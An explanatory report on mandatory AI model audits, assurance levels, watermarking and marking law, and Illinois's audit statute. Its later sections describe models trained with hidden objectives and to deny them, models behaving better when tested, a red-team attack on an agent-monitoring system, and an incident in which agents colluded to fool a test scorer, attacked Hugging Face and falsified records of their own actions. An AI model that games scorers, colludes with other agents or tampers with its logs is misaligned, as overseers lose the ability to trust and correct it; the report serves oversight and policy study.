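# Mandatory AI Model Audits and Watermarking Standards as Building Blocks for AI Law

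## What model audits and marking requirements are

A model audit is an independent check of an AI developer's claims, models and practices against stated criteria, after which the auditor reports a conclusion. A marking requirement is a legal duty to put a machine-readable signal of AI origin in or on the pictures, sound, video or text that an AI system produces. Lawmakers turn to both for much the same reason: other people have to rely on facts that the developer knows and they don't.

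A company that trains a large model knows how it tested the model, which tests went badly and what it decided to do about them. Everyone else sees only the product and what the company chooses to publish. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that these publications rarely show the exact conditions of a test, whether its result would hold elsewhere, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. More disclosure would help only up to a point, because some details are trade secrets, some would help an attacker, and many mean little to non-specialists. A company may also use a model only internally, where outsiders cannot query it. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that independent experts examine the confidential material and publish a conclusion, roughly as accountants do with a company's books.

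Someone looking at a photograph online has a smaller version of the same problem. The company that runs the image generator could know that the picture came from it, but a person who sees the picture a week later has only the image itself. Looking harder is not much help, because viewers find it increasingly difficult to tell camera images from AI-made ones, according to Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*. A mark lets the company attach information about the picture's origin to the file, but it doesn't show whether the picture is being used honestly. A real photograph with a false caption carries no AI mark, and a marked picture may be an honest illustration.

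### Audits, evaluations and inspections

Suppose a developer states that its model will not help anyone break into a computer network. A tester could check this with an evaluation, which AI researchers usually define as a test of what a model can do or tends to do. The tester might send the model a thousand requests for help with an intrusion and count how many get a useful answer. Testers could also try red-teaming, a deliberate attempt to make the model fail. The red team rewords the request, breaks it into harmless-looking pieces, pretends to be a security firm, and keeps trying until something works or time runs out. The evaluation measures how often the model helps and red-teaming finds examples of failure, but neither can prove that the model would refuse every other wording.

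An audit may use both as evidence, but it covers more ground. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this kind of work, defines an audit as a process of obtaining relevant information about something and evaluating it objectively, to determine how far it fulfils requirements set beforehand. For the claim about network intrusions, an auditor might rerun the evaluation, read the red team's report, confirm that the safeguards in the test are the ones running in the product, and ask who approved the release. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation, because a good test result for one model leaves open whether thieves could copy the model or whether staff use a less restricted version internally. (They also use "evaluation" more broadly than most, for any activity that measures or analyses a model or the organisation behind it.)

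An audit's requirements may come from a law, an industry standard or the developer's own safety framework, which is a published account of how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The source matters because a company with an undemanding framework can easily pass an audit against it.

Most proposals for audits of this kind concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. US state laws define these as models trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. Brundage and colleagues prefer to define them by performance, as models no more than a year behind the best, because they argue that capabilities affect risk more directly than computing power does.

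ISO/IEC use "conformity assessment" for any demonstration that something fulfils specified requirements, which includes both tests and audits. In EU product law, the term refers more narrowly to the procedure by which a manufacturer shows that a product meets the legal requirements before it can be sold. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, extends that procedure to AI systems it classes as high-risk. An audit of a developer, by contrast, can be repeated every year and cover conduct unrelated to any particular product launch.

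Inspection by a public authority differs from a private audit in its legal force. The inspector has legal powers to demand documents or access and can follow up with an order or a fine, whereas a private auditor sees only what a contract, or a statute behind the contract, gives access to.

### Who does the checking

How much trust a test deserves can depend on who runs it. When developers test their own models, they are doing a self-assessment, which ISO/IEC calls a "first-party" activity. It is still first-party if a consultant runs the test on the developer's behalf and under its control. A "second-party" assessment is done by a customer, such as a bank that tests a chatbot before buying it. A third party belongs to neither the developer nor its customers, and has no interest in using the product.

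Each kind of auditor has a weakness. Developers have the best access to their own systems but the least credibility. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams inside companies to narrow a review or sign off early so that a launch stays on schedule. A customer has a strong reason to look for faults that would affect its own business, but much less reason to look for harm to anyone else. Third parties have neither motive, but they often can't see enough, because most of their assessments today rest on public information and publicly available products. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues include "deep, secure access to non-public information" in their definition of a frontier AI audit.

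They also cite some evidence that outside testers find safety problems. Government institutes in the United Kingdom and the United States tested models before release, and the developers fixed the problems the institutes identified. This supports outside review, but it doesn't show how many problems the testers missed.

Government testers fit poorly into the three categories. Brundage and colleagues count government testing as third-party assessment, whereas ISO/IEC list regulators that protect consumers among the second parties because they represent users' interests. Under either label, government testing differs in practice from other testing because it has public authority behind it.

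Two further distinctions from the ISO/IEC vocabulary are useful for reading AI laws. Independence means freedom from another party's control or authority, while impartiality means objectivity about the outcome. An auditor paid by the developer may be free of the developer's control and still have a financial reason to please it. The vocabulary also distinguishes a "declaration", in which developers attest to their own compliance, from a "certification", in which a third party does so. A law that requires only a declaration may rely entirely on self-assessment.

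### Marks, fingerprints, logs and labels

Someone could ask an image generator for a realistic photograph of Milan's central station flooded a metre deep, and the picture could then spread online as news. The company behind the generator can make the picture recognisable as AI-generated in several ways.

The company can attach signed metadata, a record of origin stored in the same file as the picture. The record might state that the image is AI-generated, which system made it and when. The company's software signs the record with a secret cryptographic key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the record came from that company and that nobody has altered it since. The best-known format is C2PA, from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The record is easy to lose, because a screenshot of the flooded station is a new file that doesn't contain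 it.

A watermark is part of the picture itself. The generator changes the values of many pixels by amounts too small for the eye to notice, in a pattern that a detector can find. Because a screenshot copies the pixels, the pattern has a good chance of surviving. However, the detector makes a statistical judgement and can be wrong. Different watermarks also generally need different detectors, so a person who wants to check the flood picture has to know, or guess, whose detector to try.

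A fingerprint leaves the photograph unchanged. The company computes a compact summary of what the picture looks like and stores it in a database. When someone submits a suspicious copy, the company summarises the copy in the same way and searches for a close match. The search works because good fingerprints change little when a picture is compressed or slightly cropped. The method works only while the company maintains the database, as IPTC (2026), the news media's standards body, notes.

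Logging is cruder than fingerprinting. The company keeps an exact copy of the output and looks it up later. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) suggests logs for text and fingerprints for pictures and sound. Both techniques raise privacy questions, especially logs, which amount to an archive of what people have made. Strictly speaking, neither is a form of marking, because neither adds anything to the content.

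All of these are for machines, while a label is a notice that people can see or hear, such as the letters "AI" in a corner of the flood picture.

EU law assigns the two jobs to different parties. The provider, which develops the generator and places it on the market, must mark the output. The deployer, which uses the generator professionally, must label the result if it is a deepfake. A news site that made the flood picture would be a deployer, but a private person who made it as a joke would not. The AI Act defines a deepfake more broadly than everyday usage does, to include content that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. The picture of the station therefore qualifies even though it shows nobody's face.

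If the company never marked the picture, or someone has removed the marks, the remaining option is forensic detection, which uses software to look for traces that generators tend to leave in their output. The EU code's drafters judged in June 2026 that this method was not yet mature enough to meet the law's quality requirements.

### From statute to test

A statute seldom specifies what an engineer must build. Getting from the statute to a working watermark takes several more documents, only some of which are binding. The EU's marking requirement illustrates most of the steps.

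The top-level rule is Article 50(2) of the AI Act, which requires providers to mark their systems' outputs in a machine-readable form so that anyone checking can detect that AI made or altered them. The technical means must also be effective, interoperable (usable across different companies' systems), robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible, but Article 50(2) sets no numerical threshold for "robust". The rule binds every provider within the Act's scope, and a breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) explains.

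In many legal systems, agencies issue rules under powers that the law gives them, and these rules are also binding. For example, China's internet regulator and two ministries issued the country's regulation on synthetic media. For Article 50, the European Commission instead chose guidelines, which explain whom the duty covers and what content falls under it. Guidelines interpret a law without adding duties to it, and a court may read the law differently.

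The code of practice ranks below them. It is a voluntary document that spells out how to meet the legal duty, but the EU code still has some legal weight. The European Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Companies that sign can rely on its measures, although adherence is not conclusive proof of compliance. Those that don't sign must show that their own measures are adequate, and the authorities of different member states will judge this case by case. DLA Piper's lawyers expect that courts might also use the code as a benchmark for reasonable conduct, which claimants could then cite against a company.

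Technical standards set out details such as the format of a signed record. Standards bodies and industry groups write them, and nobody has to follow one until a law, a contract or a code refers to it, even indirectly. The EU code describes signed metadata without naming a product, but according to IPTC, C2PA is the only technology that fits the description. Audit law also relies on outside standards. An Illinois statute will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year, from 2028 at the earliest. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Brundage and colleagues describe standards for how AI companies should work with outside assessors as nascent, so a statute can make a standard binding before it is fully written.

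The test comes last and measures whether a particular system does what the standard or the code asks. For a watermark, the tester runs the detector on marked and unmarked content, before and after ordinary handling such as compression and cropping, and counts the errors. The false positive rate, the share of unmarked content that the detector wrongly reports as marked, matters a great deal because each such error casts doubt on somebody's genuine photograph. A test result is non-binding evidence, which an authority or an auditor may accept or reject. No recognised benchmarks for marking and detection existed when the European Commission published the code, so signatories test against internal benchmarks and industry practice, and the authorities may review the results. For now, compliance with the binding legal duty is therefore largely self-assessed.

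Audit and marking requirements can both start from either a targeted rule, which covers one application, or a general law, which covers AI across applications. China's 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms and 2022 regulation on synthetic media are targeted rules, while the AI Act is a general law. A targeted rule lets regulators begin with a harm they already understand, but it can quickly become outdated as the technology changes. China completed its synthetic media regulation five days before the release of ChatGPT and was drafting a separate one for generative AI within five months. A general law offers common definitions and fewer gaps, but it uses broad words like "robust" and leaves the hard decisions to more detailed documents. The two approaches can also overlap, as in the AI Act, where the deepfake provision in Article 50 is in effect a narrow rule inside a general law. Sheehan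 (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, argues that targeted rules can prepare the way for a general one by creating reusable tools, such as China's algorithm registry, a government database in which companies file information about certain algorithms.

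## How a model audit is carried out and what it can detect

Frontier AI auditing as Brundage and colleagues defined it did not yet exist when they set out their design in January 2026, although they counted a few recent reviews as early examples of its lowest level. Outside evaluators have since tried many of the steps inside AI companies, usually on one kind of risk and for a few weeks or months. Before testing begins, the evaluators and the company agree on what the evaluators will examine and what the company will let them see. Both decisions heavily affect what the evaluators can detect.

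### Scope and criteria

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four categories of risk. Intentional misuse includes a criminal using a model to write malware. Unintended behaviour includes a model permanently deleting a customer's files while tidying up. Information security covers the theft of user data or of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Emergent social phenomena include harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, and it covered every entry except those that didn't involve frontier AI or didn't cause very significant harm. They left out slower changes, such as people losing analytical skills they no longer practise, because they wanted risks that an auditor can link directly to what a company did or failed to do. An auditor who took the scope from a statute might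 cover fewer risks, since Brundage and colleagues read the frontier AI laws of California and New York as omitting the social category.

Brundage and colleagues also treat the whole company as the unit of an audit. A clean test of the public chatbot can mislead even if nobody steals the model and staff don't use a less restricted version of it. The company may have adapted another version for a particular customer, or an engineer may loosen a filter the week after the test. A model that refuses to help with a network intrusion may still complete every step of it when a program feeds it the steps one at a time. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction errors" for cases where an auditor treats one part as if it stood for the whole.

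Auditors should examine a company's models and the software around them, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. Inspecting the hardware is useful because records of how the company used its chips can reveal a large, undisclosed training run.

Auditors also need criteria, and Brundage and colleagues concede that no generally accepted set is detailed enough yet. Auditors can instead check specific claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or falsify. Apollo, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, is now testing four such claims at OpenAI. One is that models have not attempted this during internal use. A single clear case in the company's logs would refute that claim, whereas it is hard to say what would refute a claim that a model is "safe".

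A developer who writes the claims used as audit criteria can leave out the awkward ones. The audit design by Brundage and colleagues therefore lets auditors choose their own measures and widen the scope when they find something unexpected. Auditors should also write down their questions and pass marks before they see any results, so that neither side can change them afterwards.

### Access to the model, its internals and the company's records

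The minimum access an auditor can work with is black-box access, the ability to send requests and read the answers, which every customer has. This lets the auditor measure how often the public product helps with a network intrusion, at least for the requests the auditor thinks of. A company can extend black-box access without giving access to the model's internals, for example by providing unreleased versions, switching off the filters, or showing the chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. Testing a version trained not to refuse also shows what an attacker could get if the safeguards failed.

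With white-box access, auditors can examine the model's weights and activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer). They can also retrain the model, for example to test how easily its refusals can be removed. Gray-box access gives auditors only some of the internals. Auditors hope that examining the internals will reveal knowledge or goals that don't show up in conversation, though the experimental evidence for this is mixed.

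Even with complete access to the weights, an auditor could not tell who approved the release or whether managers overrode a failed test. To find out, the auditor needs incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes, decision logs and conversations with staff. The drawback of the written records is that the company being audited wrote them.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who gets which kind of access, and cites earlier research that found black-box access insufficient for many rigorous audits. Companies have reasons for caution, since someone could steal trade secrets or weights from an auditor's laptop, and export controls may restrict which foreign nationals can see certain information. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from company mergers, where a small team reads confidential files in an isolated environment,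 or having auditors work on the company's premises. They also want auditors, like financial auditors, to draw an adverse inference if a company refuses access without a good reason.

Having outside evaluators work on the developer's premises has become the main experiment in auditing in late 2026. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, call this an "embedded assessment" when the evaluators get access to systems, staff and documents comparable to that of employees who do similar work. They trace the first one to March 2026, when a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The exercise revealed several previously unknown vulnerabilities, which would have been very hard to find through the public interface because the system monitors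 what agents do inside the company.

Letting evaluators in also allows them to test models earlier. Outsiders have usually tested the final version of a model shortly before its release, but some of the most serious failures happen before then. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), such tests could not have caught the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

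The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its results. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. OpenAI grants narrower access, giving each assessor some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what the assessment needs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilots and the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise described the program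 as much more restrictive than the pledge. The difference matters most when evaluators find something they weren't looking for, because employee-level access lets them follow it into another system immediately, without having to request access beyond the original assessment.

### Reading, interviewing and testing

Auditors usually start from the company's own account of its risks and look for claims the evidence doesn't support. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (May 2026) examines the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that deals with AI automating research and development. The reviewers saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the published version, read a draft of an internal review, and received answers from Anthropic to more than two dozen questions. Reviewers with this access can check whether an argument holds together and whether the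 removed passages would change a reader's mind, but they still depend on the company for the underlying facts.

Interviews help auditors find out whether people follow the written procedures. If the policy requires a security sign-off before every release, the auditor can ask for the release checklists and ask an engineer what happened the last time the sign-off was late. Staff may describe routinely skipping steps, even if no document mentions it. Knowing who wrote a document, and under what pressure, also helps the auditor judge how far to trust it.

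Auditors test the model next, or at the same time. They can repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations to check that the reported results are real. They can add private tests that the company has never seen and so could not have trained the model to pass. Red teams try to break the safeguards with the filters on and off. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing statistical signatures of the tested model and the one customers use to confirm that they are the same.

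### What a thousand clean trials show

Suppose the auditors send the model 1,000 requests for help with an intrusion, each drawn independently from the same large pool, and the model refuses every one. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p*, the chance of 1,000 refusals in a row is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 1,000 times. At a failure rate of 0.1 percent that comes to about 37 percent, so a clean result would be unremarkable. At 0.3 percent it falls to about 5 percent. By the usual convention the auditors can then state, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.3 percent. (A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of clean trials.)

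An upper bound of 0.3 percent on the failure rate still allows for 30,000 failures if people make 10 million similar requests. The auditors have no evidence that this many will happen, but their test can't exclude it. To lower the bound to one expected failure in 10 million requests, they would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

All of this assumes that real requests resemble the trials. Attackers who find a wording that works will reuse it and pass it on, so their requests are not a random sample. The trials may also be less independent than they look, since a thousand rewordings of the same 20 requests provide less information than a thousand different requests. The product may differ from the test set-up, for example by having another filter, a search tool, or a memory of earlier conversations. Some models can detect tests and behave better during them, so good results may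 overstate their safety.

Auditors learn more by varying the test conditions and having skilled people attack the model (red-teaming) than by running more trials of the same kind, which would not fix any of these problems. However, they cannot extrapolate a failure rate from red-teaming. Records of actual use can also help because they show what people asked and what the model did.

### Findings, corrections and expiry

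The developer sees a draft before the auditors publish. Brundage and colleagues want the developer to have a fair chance to correct factual errors and supply missing evidence. They also want its objections documented so that readers can see how the auditors dealt with them. A structured procedure, such as arbitration, would handle any remaining disputes.

The company may also correct its own document in response to a review. For the February risk report, METR published both an original and an updated review. The updated review reflected changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report, and an appendix set out the differences between the two reviews. Publishing both versions lets outsiders see what the company fixed under review, whereas a reader with only the final version might conclude that there had been little to fix.

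Companies also ask for redactions, and a legitimate request can look much like a self-serving one. Charnock and colleagues would give the developer a narrow right to remove sensitive information, leave editorial control with the evaluator, and have the evaluator state whether a redaction matters to the conclusions. The terms of the OpenAI pilots partly match this proposal. According to the announcement quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask Apollo to withhold confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The rule for interviews is stricter, and Apollo can publish what it learned from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*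 (2026) describes this right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks every frontier company to allow the same openness about access and terms.

The report should state what the auditors examined and excluded, what they concluded and why, how confident they are, and what the company should fix. In Brundage and colleagues' design, the board and relevant executives receive the full text, while the public may get only a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair.

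A financial audit covers a year that has ended, but an AI company may change its product the day after the auditors leave. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions each conclusion rests on, such as the model version and the safety settings, and they want the conclusion to lapse or drop to a lower grade when one of those conditions changes materially. Auditors would review slow-changing areas such as safety culture once or twice a year, look again after a major release or a serious incident, and leave the fastest-changing parts to automated monitoring. There is no agreed definition of a material change yet. Counting every filter adjustment would void any audit within a month, while counting only new models would let a company add powerful tools to an old model and keep its certificate.

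### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to keep readers from giving a three-week test and a two-year investigation the same weight when both find no serious problems. The costs are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors see | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | One system in several versions, through an interface, with filters on and off; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
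| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Some internals of the main systems; safety documents, decision records and past incidents; staff from several departments | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full internals of all models; training data; computing records; any process or decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised hardware |
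| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | In addition, tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of what the company states and looks for glaring faults, such as a model that writes working attack code under standard tests. At AAL-2, the auditor relies on direct evidence and so has a good chance of catching carelessness, or a company that reported only its best results. Both levels assume that the company is not actively lying. An AAL-3 audit should expose most concealment. An AAL-4 audit, which Brundage and colleagues compare to the verification of arms control treaties, should remain reliable even if a company with large resources is determined to cheat.

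They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general because it matched the best existing practice, evaluators had already done it, and it provides meaningful evidence beyond a company's self-assessment at a modest price. For the companies closest to the state of the art, they set AAL-2 as a near-term goal. The newest capabilities are the least understood, so a mistake about them could do more harm, and an AAL-1 audit provides little information beyond the one system it covers. They leave open exactly where to draw the line between the two groups.

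They judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, because much of what these levels require doesn't exist in usable form. To rule out a secret training run, an auditor needs trustworthy records of what every large group of chips was doing, which are technically hard to produce. Secure environments in which the auditor can't copy the model and the company can't watch the tests had been tried only on small systems outside production. AAL-4 would also require tamper-evident logging across the company's infrastructure and several mutually independent audit teams. In January 2026 they thought that AAL-2 might be ready by the middle of the year, AAL-3 possibly by early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly by late 2027, the last two only with significant investment.

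Evaluators have since reached the depth of AAL-2 in places, but none of their pilots has its breadth. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including raw chains of thought, but the assessment window was one month. Apollo Research is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months, which is long enough for AAL-2, but they will examine only one type of unintended behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment evaluations, which are tests for behaviour such as deception.

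### Searching for hidden behaviour

Reading records and rerunning tests works best when the auditor knows what to look for. To study whether auditors can find a problem that nobody has described to them, researchers can hide one on purpose.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could uncover an objective deliberately trained into a language model. They trained the model to do whatever it believed would score well with reward models, the automated graders used in training, even where the graders were wrong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. Three teams had access to the weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Between them, they analysed the model's internals, provoked revealing behaviour and searched the data. The fourth team could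 only query the model through an interface and did not find the objective.

This result suggests that auditors need deep access, but it is not the proof it is often taken to be. The experiment tested one model, and only one team worked without the weights, so that team's skill or luck might explain part of the difference. The winning teams also had the training data, which can reveal a planted objective more directly than the weights can.

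In *AuditBench*, a later and larger test, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI system as the auditor. They built 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or holding a secret loyalty to a country. They planted each behaviour by training the model on either example conversations or invented documents that described the behaviour, then trained the model not to confess. The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned each target and ended with ten guesses, and another model judged whether any was right. They repeated this 16 times for each combination of target and set of tools.

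The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58 percent with the best tool. That tool used a second model to write many varied openings of texts, which the target continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Tools that read or altered the target's internals did less well. They raised the average success rate from about 40 to 47 percent on the models that had learned from invented documents and had the weaker training against confession, but made almost no difference on the models that had learned from example conversations. One of these tools, which pushed the target's activations toward honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3 percent.

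The two experiments tested different things, so their seemingly opposed results need not conflict. The AuditBench agent had no access to the training data. Its most successful tools also needed more than a public chat window, where users can't remove the chat format and make a model continue raw text. Sheshadri and colleagues do show that access to internals helps little if the auditor can't interpret what it finds. Their agent often had useful evidence available but ignored the tool, mistook noise for a signal, or failed to turn the evidence into a correct guess. A stronger model might do better.

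The results also varied with the target. Using chat alone, the agent identified a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. The best tool worked in more than 80 percent of runs on models trained on invented documents, but its advantage largely disappeared on the hardest of the other models. An auditor of a commercial model would not know in advance which kind of case it was. Unlike in real audits, every AuditBench model had something to find, and the agent could be wrong nine times out of ten and still score a success. A regulator therefore cannot infer from the success rate how often such an agent would report a problem in a harmless model.

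### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of AI agents, each meant to work alone. Many were given, by mistake, tasks that were impossible to solve in the required way. Some of these agents found they could leave each other messages in a shared software store, began working together to find ways to cheat, and ended up attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI then invited outsiders to investigate. This was an incident investigation rather than an audit against criteria, but it is one of the few published cases in which outsiders describe in detail what a frontier developer let them see.

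Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they agreed with the company on seven questions to investigate, mostly about what the agents did and why. They received a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

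The first batch of data held only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked out by searching for signs of the intrusion. This selection could easily exaggerate how many agents took part in the attack. After the investigators pointed this out, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board, which was a simpler selection rule. To check for missing transcripts, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board.

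From this material, the investigators established that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 of them had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed more at learning how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that the agents could fool it, than at stealing answers. Some agents had also tampered with the record of their own actions. At least 96 transcripts contained commands whose displayed output was false. These were small, obvious experiments, but the investigators could not rule out better-hidden ones.

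The investigators could not query the research model behind about 95 percent of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. They therefore could not rerun the situation with one detail changed to see whether the model would behave differently. They also could not search OpenAI's infrastructure directly and had to request each set of data from the company.

Most transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5 percent of the attackers had also run on this model. The analysis agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. One described an agent's use of stolen credentials and a misleading label without making clear that the act was malicious and deceptive. METR could not rule out that the model had lied in some of its analysis, and was less confident in its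 conclusions than it would have been about a simpler incident.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the high-level scope and terms of the work. It also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed emphasis and tone in places as a result. METR acknowledged that it depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It said these considerations affected some of its drafting decisions, but that it stands by its substantive conclusions. It also said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing that was important to the investigators.

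The agreement on scope imposed the largest limits. It excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and the later period in which agents compromised OpenAI's own systems. It also excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned repairs would work, which are probably the first questions a regulator would have asked.

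## Laws that require developers to hire an auditor

METR's researchers could investigate the July incident only because OpenAI let them in, and they covered only the questions both sides had agreed on. A statute can require a developer to admit an auditor and can set the subject of the audit in advance. Illinois is the only US state that has passed such a statute for frontier AI, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, despite what Skadden describes as strong opposition from the Trump administration to any state law regulating AI developers. Law firms have published summaries that differ on several points from the enrolled text, the version both chambers passed, and some of the differences affect what an audit can establish.

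### Who needs an auditor, and from when

The audit duty applies to large frontier developers. A developer meets the computing threshold of 10^26 operations as soon as it starts training a frontier model. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a company can't stay under the threshold by splitting the training into stages. The $500 million revenue threshold applies to the combined gross revenue of the company and its affiliates in the previous calendar year.

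All revenue counts, whether or not it comes from AI. A laboratory with $40 million in sales would need an auditor if it belonged to a retailer with $2 billion in revenue, but not if it were independent. The Act doesn't cover models trained with less computing power than its threshold, whatever they can do.

The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million during 2028 would qualify at the start of 2029 and need an auditor from about 1 April. It must then retain one every year. Some of the law's other duties begin before 2028. Large developers must, for example, file a statement of their ownership and contact details with the state from 1 January 2027, although the law firm Cooley gives 1 January 2028 as the law's effective date.

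The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit. The duty to publish a safety framework also begins on 1 January 2028, so an auditor who started work that week would have almost no record of compliance to examine. The first informative reports may therefore not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* argues that the similar laws of California, New York and Illinois have become a de facto national standard, because developers of the most advanced models will offer them in all three states. By the same reasoning, the audit requirement can affect the whole American industry even though only Illinois has one.

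### Choosing, paying and admitting the auditor

In Illinois, the developer chooses its own auditor, and no official has to approve the choice. The state has no licence or register for these auditors, but they must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm with a record of hiring such specialists could qualify, and so could a small research group.

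Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. This clearly rules out an auditor who owns shares in the developer, or a developer that has invested in the auditor. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is less clear whether the rule excludes a firm that earns far more from consulting for the developer than from auditing it. The audit report must at least disclose any conflicts of interest that the people who worked on it have, and the auditor's procedures for managing them.

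The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results, so a bonus for a clean report would be illegal. The developer may still hire a more lenient firm the following year, which gives auditors who want repeat business a reason to be lenient. Older audit mandates have the same problem.

The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer may impose security rules to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. It can make the auditor read files on its premises, forbid copying, restrict note-taking and demand confidentiality. These rules resemble the isolated reading rooms that Brundage and colleagues borrowed from company mergers, and they make it easier for a developer to show an outsider its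 most sensitive files. They also make the audit harder, because an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to compare a policy from March with a decision log from October, or to let a colleague recheck the comparison.

The right of access covers "materials", but the Act doesn't mention interviews with staff or use of the model itself. An auditor could argue that both are reasonably necessary. For example, the report has to assess whether senior staff have real power to enforce the rules, and an organisation chart is poor evidence of that. A developer might reply that documents are enough. No Illinois court has had a case on this, so the depth of the first audits will depend partly on how much access the auditors insist on.

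### The report and its readers

The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the requirements, describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements where appropriate. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail and list the audit's methods, the kinds of information the auditor reviewed, and the names of the people involved. The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results.

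The report goes to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. The developer makes the redactions itself and may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the information.

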